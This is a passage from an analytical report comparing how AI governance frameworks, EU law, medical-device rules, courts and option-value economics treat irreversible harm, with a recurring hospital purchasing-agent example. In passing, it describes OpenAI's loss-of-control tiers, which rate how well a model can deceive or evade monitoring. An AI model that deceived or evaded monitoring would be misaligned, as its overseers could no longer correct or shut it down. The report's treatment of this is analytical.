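If the hospitals' agent ran on Claude, a pause before destructive actions would help when it was about to delete the old ordering database, but would help much less with the drip-bag suppliers. No single order closes a factory, so the agent has no obvious moment to stop and ask. To notice the problem, Claude would have to consider how its orders affect the market over several years. Its general instruction to weigh reversibility allows for this, but that judgment is much harder than recognizing a command that deletes files. Anthropic's constitution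 describes the company's aims, and only tests of the model can establish how closely Claude follows it.

### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission publishes a three-chapter Code of Practice that the companies behind these models may sign. The Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as a set of practices for managing systemic risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models, and says companies can rely on it to comply with the Act.

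A company that signs the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others. Appendix 1.2.2 lists characteristics that can help make a risk systemic, including that it is "difficult or impossible to reverse". This covers permanent changes and lasting ones that would take extraordinary effort or resources to remedy. The list has separate entries for risks that develop very quickly and for those that trigger or worsen other risks.

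Reversibility therefore helps a company decide which additional risks to examine. The company then estimates how large each risk is. For this stage, Measure 3.4 calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, in a format such as a score or a risk matrix, but doesn't mention reversibility. An assessor can still give a permanent harm a higher severity rating, but doesn't have to. Two companies could therefore identify the same risk partly because it is irreversible, yet only one of them might factor that into its rating.

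OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company applies the Code, and also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. To decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, OpenAI considers the quality of the safeguards and "the scale and probability of harm", which doesn't include reversibility. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the "instantaneous or irremediable" test still affects which abilities it tracks. Once OpenAI tracks an ability, the risk level depends mostly on what a model can do.

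OpenAI defines loss of control, one of the four risks, as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This risk is partly about reversibility, because people who can't shut a model down can't end the harm it is causing. But the company's three tiers for this risk measure how well a model works on its own and how well it can deceive or evade monitoring. They don't include how long it would take to remove a model from the organizations that rely on it. The hospitals' purchasing agent could be in the lowest tier, since it deceives nobody, and still take a year to replace.

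OpenAI's numerical thresholds also fit sudden events better than gradual harm. Systemic risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". The definition introduces these thresholds with the word "including", so other severe harms could also count. But if a thousand hospitals each lost $2 million a year because their suppliers had closed, an assessor might not find any single incident behind the total loss of $2 billion a year.

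This document covers manipulation again because the Code does. OpenAI calls its method for that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring works reasonably well for influence that fades, because the company can detect a campaign and stop it, but detection may come too late for an election.

### Why two days for infrastructure and ten for a death?

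The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and irreversibility appears in the shortest one. Under Measure 9.3, a company has to send its first report to the EU's AI Office within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
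- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

If the deadlines followed reversibility, a death would come first or share first place, because it is the clearest example of an irreversible harm. Instead, its deadline is five times as long as the one for infrastructure. Stolen weights, which are also practically impossible to recover once someone has copied them, have the second-shortest deadline. The order of the deadlines doesn't show that the EU treats irreversible harm as the worst kind, or that it considers a broken power grid worse than a death.

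The deadlines probably reflect how urgently the authorities need to act. A power grid failure can spread to hospitals and water supplies within hours, and an early report gives other operators time to disconnect the same AI system. After a death, it may take longer to establish whether the AI system was involved, and a few more days may matter less to anyone else. This is an inference from the list, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because a model that has contributed to one death might soon contribute to another. The AI Act has the same two-day and ten-day limits for high-risk systems, so the Code follows an order that EU lawmakers had already chosen.

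The word "irreversible" in the list does affect when, and whether, a company must report. If a company decides that a serious blackout is reversible, the two-day deadline doesn't apply. The company may have fifteen days instead, if the blackout did serious damage to property, or it may not have to report at all. But the list sets no deadline for reversible disruption of the same infrastructure, so we can't tell from it how much of the urgency comes from irreversibility.

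A company also has to judge reversibility when it knows the least about the damage. Suppose an AI system shuts down part of a regional power grid. The next day, engineers expect to restore it within a week, so the company concludes that the disruption is reversible. Twelve days later, they discover that the shutdown destroyed several large transformers, which will take fourteen months to replace. The company made an honest mistake, but the authorities lost the early warning that the deadline was meant to provide. A cautious company would report anyway and correct the report later, but a less cautious one has a reason to believe the engineers' most optimistic estimate.

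A rule could avoid this by using a fact the company can observe, such as whether service is still down after 24 hours. The rule would then cover more reversible disruptions, but an unnecessary first report does far less harm than a late one.

### Frameworks without a reversibility rating

Incident databases, which collect reports of past AI harms, generally don't rate reversibility separately. In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a framework for deciding whether an event counts as AI harm. An analyst identifies who or what was harmed, what happened, which AI system was involved and how the harm connects to that system's behavior. The analyst also records whether the harm was tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, such as a loss of privacy. None of these categories covers whether the harm can be undone. MIT's AI Incident Tracker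 scores the severity of reported incidents for several types of harm, but it doesn't score reversibility separately either.

This omission is understandable, since most reports come from news articles written soon after an event, when nobody knows how the recovery will go. An early report on RealPage's rent-setting software, for instance, couldn't have included how much money tenants would get back years later. Someone would have to return to old incidents to add that information to a database.

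In its work on defining AI incidents, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists reversibility as one of several dimensions of harm, alongside severity, scope and time frame. This is a useful reminder that reversibility and severity may differ. But a list of dimensions isn't enough for two analysts to rate the same incident the same way, and a database would need consistent ratings before anyone could compare incidents by how hard they are to undo.

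### How the frameworks would treat a slow change

The table compares where reversibility comes in and what depends on it.

| Framework | How reversibility appears | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Irremediability, as part of severity | Which harms a company addresses first |
| HUDERIA | Reversibility, beside scale and scope | How serious a possible harm is |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Part of the impact score | Human involvement and approval |
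| AI Act, Article 7(2) | "easily corrigible or reversible" | Whether a use joins the high-risk list |
| AI Act, serious incidents | "serious and irreversible disruption" | Whether an infrastructure failure qualifies |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "instantaneous or irremediable" | Which abilities OpenAI tracks most closely |
| Anthropic's constitution | Weighed together with severity | What Claude agrees to do |
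| Code of Practice, identifying risks | "difficult or impossible to reverse" | Which additional risks a company examines |
| Code of Practice, estimating risks | Not mentioned | Nothing, unless the assessor includes it in severity |
| CSET and MIT | No separate rating | Nothing directly |

These frameworks cover different systems, so a gap in one isn't necessarily a fault. Canada's directive, for example, covers administrative decisions by federal institutions and wouldn't apply to a hospital's purchasing software. But most of them are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small, reversible steps.

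When the two drip-bag suppliers close after four years, the AI Act and the Code require no report until a shortage hurts someone or disrupts the hospitals, by which time the factories have gone. Under OpenAI's test, the change probably counts as remediable because it is slow and a health ministry could pay for a new factory. The loss is also much too small to meet the test. An incident database would include the eventual shortage if a journalist wrote about it, but not the thousands of orders that led to it.

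Regular reassessment could help. Canadian departments have to review their assessments on a schedule and when a system's functions or scope change. The scheduled reviews matter more for lock-in, because an organization can become dependent on software that hasn't changed. Even then, the reviewer would need to ask what alternatives the hospitals still have, which an assessment of the software alone wouldn't cover.

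The UN's rule about delay fits this case best. Once the second supplier starts laying off workers, the hospitals can still save it by giving it some of their orders, at a cost of perhaps a few cents per bag, but a year later they would need someone to build a factory.

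## How do environmental, medical and legal assessments treat damage that cannot be undone?

Environmental scientists, medical regulators and judges dealt with irreversible damage long before AI risk frameworks existed. Some environmental methods rate reversibility on its own scale. Medical regulators include irreversibility in their definitions of the worst harms, and courts use it to decide whether to act before they know which side is right.

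### A separate rating for reversibility

The risk researchers Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, rate how long damage lasts and whether anyone can undo it separately from how large it is. Their scheme has nine criteria:

- Extent of damage: the deaths, injuries or other losses
- Probability of occurrence
- Incertitude: how much remains unknown after experts have estimated the probability
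- Ubiquity: how widely the damage spreads
- Persistency: how long it lasts
- Reversibility: whether people can restore the earlier situation, for example by replanting a forest
- Delay effect: how much time passes between the cause and the damage
- Violation of equity: whether some people get the benefits while others bear the risk
- Potential of mobilization: how likely the risk is to cause public conflict

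*Prometheus unbound*, an earlier report with similar criteria, lists irreversibility instead, described as the "impossible restoration" of the earlier situation. The 2002 wording leaves more room for degrees. The earlier report also ties ubiquity to justice among people alive today and persistency to justice between generations. This is one reason to rate them separately from the extent of damage, since it may matter whether the same hundred injuries happen to the people who accepted the risk or to their grandchildren.

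Klinke and Renn don't add the ratings into a score. They look for patterns among them, and each pattern puts a risk in one of six classes, whose names come from Greek myth:

| Class | Pattern | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Huge damage, very low probability | Nuclear power plants | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Huge damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Uncertain damage and probability | Some uses of genetic engineering | Precautionary |
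| Pandora | Uncertain damage and probability, but persistent and widespread effects | Persistent organic pollutants | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | High damage and probability, long delay | Climate change | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low damage and probability, high public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

Regulators using a risk-based strategy rely on scientific estimates to reduce the potential for disaster. With a precautionary strategy, they limit a risk before scientists understand it well, and with a discursive strategy, they try to build awareness and agreement.

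Risks that are persistent and hard to reverse belong to the Pandora class if their damage is still uncertain. For these, Klinke and Renn recommend limiting how far and how long a substance can spread, and developing substitutes for it. Suppose two chemicals go on sale, and toxicologists discover ten years later that both are harmful. If half of the first chemical breaks down every week, more than 99% of it is gone within two months of a ban. If half of the second breaks down every ten years, an eighth of it is still there 30 years after the ban. Regulators can reasonably wait for evidence about the first chemical, but waiting is much riskier with the second.

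However, irreversibility alone doesn't lead to precaution. Many effects of climate change are irreversible, yet Klinke and Renn put it in the Cassandra class because its damage and probability are high and the main obstacle is that people don't take distant harm seriously. A dam failure is in the Damocles class whether or not the valley below can recover. The separate rating for irreversibility therefore matters most when experts don't know how large the damage will be.

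The experts who rate a risk must also decide what counts as "high" persistency, so two panels could put the same chemical in different classes. The scheme has no formula for settling such disagreements, and Klinke and Renn want experts to consult the people a risk affects. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) applies similar criteria and classes to systemic risks, whose harm often spreads beyond the area where it starts.

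### A criterion without a weight

EU law also lists reversibility separately, but doesn't attach a strategy to it. Projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects must be assessed before a country allows them. Annex III of *Directive 2014/52/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lists what to consider about each impact, including its magnitude, intensity and probability. Reversibility is on the same line as onset, duration and frequency.

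These criteria help authorities decide which projects need a full assessment. Some large projects always need one. For many others, such as urban developments and waste plants, countries decide case by case or set thresholds, and they must consider the relevant Annex III criteria when they do. An authority can therefore require a full assessment because a project's impact would be irreversible. But the directive assigns no particular weight to reversibility, so an authority can consider it, decide that the impact is too small to matter, and still comply.

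Under the European Union (2014) directive, if a full assessment is necessary, the developer prepares the report, and the public authority then consults others and examines it. The developer's experts therefore usually make the first judgment about reversibility, although their client wants permission to build. The EU has no accreditation system for these consultants, according to the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment's *ESIA profile*. The directive requires "competent experts" but lets each country decide how to ensure their competence.

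Experts can honestly disagree about whether damage is reversible, because the answer depends on what has to recover. If a developer clears an old woodland and plants a new one nearby, a consultant who looks at tree cover might call the loss reversible within 40 years. An ecologist who looks at the soil and the insects that live in very old trees might call it irreversible.

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh et al., 2020) examined assessments from seven countries and found that they rated few impacts as significant. Few mine assessments covered a long enough period to be cautious about effects on water, and assessments often described mitigation measures as effective without clearly explaining why. The study didn't isolate ratings of reversibility, but a short assessment period can hide lasting damage, and an assessor who assumes that restoration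 will work can make almost any damage look reversible.

A separate EU law on protected habitats gives irreversibility much more weight. In *Sweetman* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Irish road that would permanently destroy about 1.5 of the roughly 270 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat, in a protected site. The court ruled that a lasting and irreparable loss of this kind harms the integrity of the site. An authority may then approve the project only if there is an overriding public interest and no alternative. The loss was only about half a percent of the site's limestone pavement, so an assessor who looked mainly at its size might have called it minor.

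### Irreversibility as part of magnitude

The IPCC identifies "key risks" from climate change by considering their magnitude, likelihood and timing, and people's ability to respond. In its latest assessment, it counts irreversibility as part of magnitude, along with how pervasive the consequences are, how much they change things, and whether they could push a system past a threshold or spread to other systems. In its 2014 assessment, it listed irreversibility separately from magnitude.

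It is hard to tell whether this change affected which risks made the list. The scientists who write the assessment apply the criteria by expert judgment, without numerical weights. They assessed 127 global and regional key risks. The label identifies risks that deserve governments' attention but doesn't oblige governments to act.

Irreversibility also appears elsewhere in the same assessment. The IPCC sorts climate risks into five broad "reasons for concern", and the Met Office's *Reasons for concern* describes one of them as "abrupt, drastic or irreversible changes in physical or ecological systems". The collapse of an ice sheet could therefore count as large partly because it is irreversible, and also belong to a category whose description includes irreversibility. This overlap does little harm because the IPCC doesn't add the two lists together, but in a numerical score it could count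 the same loss twice.

### Permanent injury in medical-device ratings

Companies that make medical devices usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. It lets each manufacturer choose its own severity levels. Many manufacturers use five levels like these, which come from an example in the 2007 edition:

- Catastrophic: death
- Critical: permanent impairment or life-threatening injury
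- Serious: injury or impairment that requires professional medical care
- Minor: temporary injury or impairment that doesn't require professional care
- Negligible: inconvenience or temporary discomfort

The level helps determine whether the manufacturer must reduce a risk before selling the device. The manufacturer also decides which risks are acceptable, so two companies can reach different decisions about the same injury.

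This scale rates any permanent injury, however small, as at least critical. Taken literally, it ranks a slight but permanent loss of feeling in one fingertip above a broken hip that heals after surgery, though most patients would probably prefer the numb fingertip. A company can avoid this result with more detailed definitions, but then it has to decide how much permanence should count compared with pain and disability.

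The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sorts medical devices into four classes, from I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to IIb if the resulting decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an "irreversible deterioration". A program that looks for strokes on brain scans could therefore be in class III, since a missed stroke can leave a patient permanently paralyzed.

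The wording for class III doesn't include "serious" before "irreversible", so software that could cause slight but permanent hearing loss might need a higher class than software that could cause a dangerous infection from which patients recover. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, noticed that draft EU guidance had added the word, which suggests that the drafters saw the problem too. The European Commission's published guidance kept the regulation's wording but added that the harm must be "reasonably likely" if the software gives incorrect information. Without that condition, a long chain of unlikely events could put almost any medical software in class III. The condition also makes the class, which seems to measure severity, depend partly on likelihood.

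A medical device's class affects how much checking it gets. According to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), only makers of class I devices can certify their own products. Makers of software in the other classes need a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before sale. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. The manufacturer makes the initial classification based on the device's intended purpose, so it can influence the result to some extent by how it describes that purpose.

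Manufacturers, notified bodies and national authorities don't always agree about these classes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that notified bodies' assessment practices differ for medical devices generally, but it doesn't show how often assessors disagree about irreversibility. The proposal's new Rule 11 would reserve class III for software intended for a "critical situation" with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported that a Commission official wanted to align the classes better with clinical risk and avoid putting software in too high a class.

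COCIR, a trade association whose members would benefit from lower risk classes, thinks the new rule would still cause disputes because it doesn't make clear whether the risk has to come from the software's output, the disease or the wider situation. It suggests moving software from class III to IIa if a health professional oversees its use, even where the possible harm is death or irreversible deterioration. Oversight may reduce the chance of a mistake without making an injury such as paralysis any easier to reverse.

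COCIR's simpler fallback version would remove class III for software and treat serious and irreversible deterioration alike, so irreversibility would no longer put software in a higher class. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported in June that negotiations were continuing and that the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

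### Irreparable harm in court

A lawsuit can take years, and some harm may be permanent by the time a court decides. A judge can prevent this with a preliminary injunction, an order that makes someone do or stop doing something until the case is over. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required anyone who asks for one to show four things:

- They are likely to win the case.
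- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
- The balance of hardship favors them.
- An injunction is in the public interest.

Courts consider harm irreparable if a remedy at the end of the case, usually money, couldn't repair it. This test doesn't measure severity, so a large loss may not qualify if the defendant can repay it. But in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), several Supreme Court justices considered even a brief loss of free speech irreparable, because nobody can restore the chance to speak at that time.

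An American appeals court turned the decision into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Let $P$ be the chance that the plaintiff will win, $H_p$ the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and $H_d$ the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge should grant it when

$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d$$

Suppose a drip-bag supplier claims that a rival is illegally pressuring hospitals to stop buying from it, and has a 60% chance of winning. Without an injunction, the supplier will lose $5 million that the court could later make the rival repay, and another $1 million that it could never recover. An injunction would cost the rival $500,000 that it could never recover. The expected unrecoverable loss is $600,000 from wrongly refusing the injunction (60% of $1 million) and $200,000 from wrongly granting it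 (40% of $500,000), so the judge should grant it. The $5 million doesn't count because the supplier could recover it. If the supplier could recover its entire loss, the judge should refuse the injunction, however large that loss was.

This works well if money repairs the harm, but courts sometimes assume too easily that it does. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a government employee wanted to keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled that a temporary loss of income isn't normally irreparable, because she could recover the pay later. It added that a lack of savings or trouble finding another job wouldn't usually change this. But if a worker loses her home while she waits, back pay doesn't return her to her earlier situation. Courts are more cautious about environmental harm. In *Amoco Production v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court wrote that money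 can seldom adequately remedy it.

A court can refuse an injunction even when the harm is irreparable. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The court ruled for the Navy, holding that even if the groups had shown irreparable harm, the need for realistic training outweighed it.

It is also unclear how much the irreparable injury requirement influences judges. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock read more than 1,400 cases for *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991) and concluded that the requirement rarely determines the final remedy, because judges who want to issue a permanent injunction can nearly always find a reason why money wouldn't be enough. He thought it mattered more for preliminary injunctions, where the judge might be burdening someone who has done nothing wrong. His conclusion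 depends on his reading of the judges' written reasons, which may not be what persuaded them.

### Acting early in competition cases

The European Commission can order a company to change its behavior before it finishes a competition investigation. Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, it can do this only if it has found an apparent violation and the case is urgent because of a risk of "serious and irreparable damage to competition". The Commission both investigates the company and decides whether to issue the order, but the company can challenge the order in the EU's courts.

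The rule concerns damage to competition rather than to a single competitor. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice had let the Commission act to prevent serious and irreparable damage to the company that complained. Under the current wording, it would not be enough for the drip-bag supplier to show that it might close. The Commission would want to know whether the closure would leave hospitals without a real choice, and how hard it would be for another supplier to enter the market.

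The Commission didn't use this power until October 2019, fifteen years after the regulation took effect. It ordered Broadcom, a chip maker, to stop applying terms that encouraged six large customers to buy exclusively or almost exclusively from it. The Commission feared that Broadcom's rivals would otherwise leave the market before the investigation ended. A year later, it closed the case after Broadcom made binding promises about its contracts. The order may have prevented permanent damage, but nobody can know whether the rivals would have left.

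Early action can also cause irreparable harm. In 2001, under the older rules, the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sells data on drug sales, to give its competitors a license to use its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. An EU court suspended the order within months, partly because the order could do IMS lasting damage even if the company later won its case. The Commission withdrew the order in 2003.

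Some countries have chosen a lower threshold. In 2014, the UK replaced "serious, irreparable damage" with "significant damage", so its competition authority can act before the harm becomes irreversible. France requires serious and immediate harm, and its authority has issued interim orders far more often than the Commission. The lower threshold probably isn't the only reason, since French companies can formally request an interim order when they complain, whereas under Regulation 1/2003 the Commission acts only on its own initiative.

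## What is lost when an option closes, beyond the damage itself?

An interim order keeps things as they are until a court or an authority knows more. Economists have worked out how to value such a delay, and why an irreversible choice can be a mistake even when its expected benefits equal its expected harms.

### The value of waiting to find out

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that irreversible development of land also removes the chance to act on later information. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of an authority that can preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it, but doesn't yet know the costs and benefits of logging. If it preserves the forest, it can still allow logging once it knows more, but if it allows logging now, anything it learns later comes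 too late to save the forest. Arrow and Fisher concluded that decision-makers should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to reflect "the loss of options it entails". The economist Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974, and called it the irreversibility effect.

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when useful information will arrive later. It equals the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning.

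Suppose the hospital group is deciding whether to integrate its purchasing agent fully, so that every department has to order through it. Integration saves 10 million euros this year. After that, it brings either a further gain of 60 million or a loss of 80 million, with equal probability. The group will know which within a year, whether or not it has integrated the agent. The table ignores interest and gives all values in millions of euros:

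| Choice | If integration works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate for good | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 − 80 = −70 | 0 |
| Wait without learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Integrate, and undo it at cost *k* if it fails | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 − *k* | 40 − 0.5*k* |

Waiting without learning is worth 0 because a group that had learned nothing by next year would expect integration to lose 10 million on average and would decline it. An assessor who compares only the first two rows finds them equal. But a group that waits and learns can integrate if the news is good and decline if it is bad, which is worth 30 million. The quasi-option value is therefore 30 − 0 = 30 million. This doesn't assume the group is risk-averse, since the table compares average payoffs in euros.

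The 30 million is a correction to a calculation that left out what the group could have decided later, not a further injury on top of the 80 million loss. If an assessor has already compared integrating now with waiting and learning, deducting another 30 million from integration would be double counting.

The last row shows how much the ability to reverse the decision matters. If undoing the integration costs less than 20 million, the group should go ahead now, because it collects this year's savings and can still escape the loss. If undoing it costs between 20 and 80 million, waiting is better. Above 80 million, the group would rather bear the loss than pay to undo the integration, so it is irreversible in practice, even if engineers know how to remove it.

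### A large option value doesn't always mean wait

Investment economists use "option value" in a slightly different sense, which the OECD calls confusing. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if the decision-maker preserves the choice. The investment version is the net value of preserving the choice, given that learning will happen.

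The quasi-option value and the gain from waiting are both 30 million in the table, but only because integrating for good is worth 0. If this year's savings were 25 million instead of 10 million, integrating for good would be worth 15 million. The quasi-option value would still be 30 million, but the group would gain only 15 million by waiting. With savings of 45 million, integrating for good would be worth 35 million, and the group should do it now, even though the quasi-option value would be the same. An assessor who reports a quasi-option value of 30 million therefore also needs to report what the group gives up by waiting.

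### What kind of learning counts?

In a later paper, which Sunstein quotes, Fisher gives three conditions for an option value. Future costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible.

The information also has to arrive before the option closes. If the agent's supplier withdraws its offer in six months and the group needs a year to find out whether integration works, waiting is worth nothing.

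And the information has to be able to change the decision. Suppose that instead of certainty, the group gets a test that gives the right answer with probability $p$, whether integration would work or fail. After a good result, integration is worth $60p - 80(1-p)$ on average. The group gets a good result half the time, so waiting for the test is worth

$$0.5 \times (140p - 80) = 70p - 40$$

if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. A perfect test is worth 30 million and an 80% accurate one is worth 16 million. A test that is right 57% of the time is worth nothing, because the group would decline even after a good result. So it isn't enough for an assessor to say that more research is under way. They should ask which result would lead the group to choose differently, and how likely that result is.

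### Business investments as options

Companies face the same problem when they build factories. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that most investment spending is largely irreversible, because the company can't get the money back, and that the company can usually delay investing to wait for news about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck built a theory of investment on this, known as the real options approach, in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can invest but hasn't yet holds something like a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. When it invests, it "kills" that option, and Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the investment's cost.

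Irreversibility in this sense is very common. Sunstein notes that even office computers are partly irreversible investments, because they resell for much less than they cost. When an investment is fully reversible, according to *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, uncertainty has no effect on when to invest, and a company only has to compare current revenue with the current cost of capital. The same is true in the hospital example. If undoing the integration is free, integrating now is worth 40 million and waiting is worth 30 million. The difference is exactly this year's savings, however uncertain later years are.

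Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained both the size and the timing of Canadian copper mines' investments in capacity. Copper has a public price, so a mine's owners can see every day whether expansion looks more or less attractive. A hospital group has no such price for the risk that its suppliers will close, so it may find its option much harder to value.

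Real options also include rights to abandon a project, expand it or scale it back. Suppose the agent's supplier offers a contract that caps the cost of leaving at 10 million euros, which makes integrating worth 35 million. This right to leave is worth more if the group can't wait. If the group could otherwise wait and learn, the clause adds only 5 million to its best alternative. If it has to decide today and would otherwise have to integrate for good or not at all, the clause adds the full 35 million.

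### Does the prospect of learning always favor flexibility?

The hospital group faces an all-or-nothing choice, but many choices are a matter of degree. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need revising when developers can choose how much to build. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, had already given a general condition under which the prospect of learning leads people to keep more flexibility.

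In his model, someone makes a first choice $x$, then receives news and makes a second choice. The initial uncertainty stays the same, and only the amount of news varies. One source of news is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their goals, would do at least as well with it as with the other.

Let $J(x, b)$ be the best result the person can still expect after choosing $x$ and ending up with beliefs $b$. The effect of more expected learning depends on $J_x$, the value of slightly more $x$:

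- If $J_x$ is convex in the beliefs, more expected learning raises $x$.
- If $J_x$ is concave, more expected learning lowers $x$.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

More informative news spreads out the beliefs people might end up with but leaves their average unchanged. This spread raises the average value of a convex (upward-curving) function of those beliefs and lowers the average value of a concave one.

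Epstein applies this to a planner who can turn farmland into highways but can't turn highways back into farmland. Here $x$ is the amount of farmland the planner leaves alone at first. An extra hectare has value later only if the planner turns out to want more farmland than is left. Otherwise they can pave it then, and they gain nothing from having kept it. Its later value is therefore either zero or a positive amount that depends on what the planner learns, which makes $J_x$ convex. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore pave less now.

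Saving money works differently, even though spending is also irreversible. Someone who expects to learn more about investments has a reason to save, because they will be able to use the money better. But they can also worry less about the future, which is a reason to spend. Epstein shows that the balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike proportional swings in what they consume. More expected learning increases saving if this number is below 1, reduces it if above 1, and has no effect at 1.

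The effect can be small. Take a person who spreads their wealth over three years. Money they save in the first year keeps its value, and money they invest in the second year either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal probability. Epstein's formulas give the share of wealth that they save in the first year:

| Relative risk aversion | Learns nothing before investing | Learns the result before investing |
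|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Another ambiguous case is a company that orders machines first and hires workers after learning more about prices. Better information later is a reason to order fewer machines now if workers can easily replace them, but it can be a reason to order more if machines and workers are mainly useful together.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning favors keeping options open in more cases than economists generally recognize. But the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which is consistent with Epstein's result for saving.

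Epstein's result is that expecting to learn more never makes an all-or-nothing, irreversible commitment more attractive. If the hospitals can integrate one department at a time, the farmland model probably fits best, and they should integrate fewer departments while they wait for news. But maintaining the old ordering procedure costs money every year, and a group that expects a thorough trial next year may feel safer and spend less on that fallback now, much as the risk-averse saver does. So an assessor shouldn't assume that a promise of future research will make an organization more careful in the meantime.

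### Control is easiest when people know the least

In these models, information arrives whether or not anyone acts, but people often learn about a new technology's harm only by using it. David Collingridge described the resulting problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

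Suppose the cost of undoing the hospitals' integration with the agent starts at zero and rises by 2 million euros a month as more departments connect their software to it. If the group would need six months to discover that integration had failed, undoing it would cost 12 million euros, and the decision to integrate would be worth 34 million on average. If the group would need 18 months, undoing it would cost 36 million, and the average value would fall to 22 million.

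Waiting would be worth more than 22 million if the group could learn as much without using the agent. If it can't, waiting is worth nothing, and the group should integrate even though leaving may cost 36 million. The dilemma is therefore a weak argument for delay when only use can reveal the harm, but a much better one for spending money to keep the cost of leaving low. If the hospitals store their records in a standard format, for instance, that cost might rise by only 1 million a month, reaching 18 million after 18 months. Integration would then be worth 31 million instead of 22 million, so the group should be willing to pay up to 9 million for the standard format. Collingridge similarly favored technologies that people can correct when they turn out badly.

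A small trial is another way to learn. Suppose one hospital in a group of ten integrates the agent, with a tenth of the savings and a tenth of the possible loss. Even if that hospital can never go back, the trial is worth

$$1 + 0.5 \times 60 - 0.5 \times 8 = 27$$

million euros, provided it shows whether integration would work everywhere. That is nearly as good as learning for free. But the trial won't reveal harms that appear only at full scale. One hospital's orders are too few to put a drip-bag factory out of business, so the trial could go perfectly and the suppliers could still close once all ten hospitals use the agent.

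The group could also let another hospital group go first. This works for a single group, but if every group waits, nobody learns anything.

An option can close even before abandoning a chosen course becomes expensive. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that approval without a proper study is itself harmful because it raises the risk of environmental damage. One reason he gave was that people are reluctant to tear down what they have built. Even an excellent study may therefore change nothing if it comes after construction. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) sees an implicit understanding of option value in this law, which fits his description of precaution as paying a premium to preserve the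 status quo while new information comes in.

The hospitals' managers might be just as reluctant to abandon a system they have praised in public. Before they integrate the agent, they could protect the option of removing it by writing down which results would make them do so.

### Waiting can close options too

Sunstein's main objection to treating irreversibility as a simple reason for caution is that freezing the status quo can also do permanent damage. He writes that decision-makers often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

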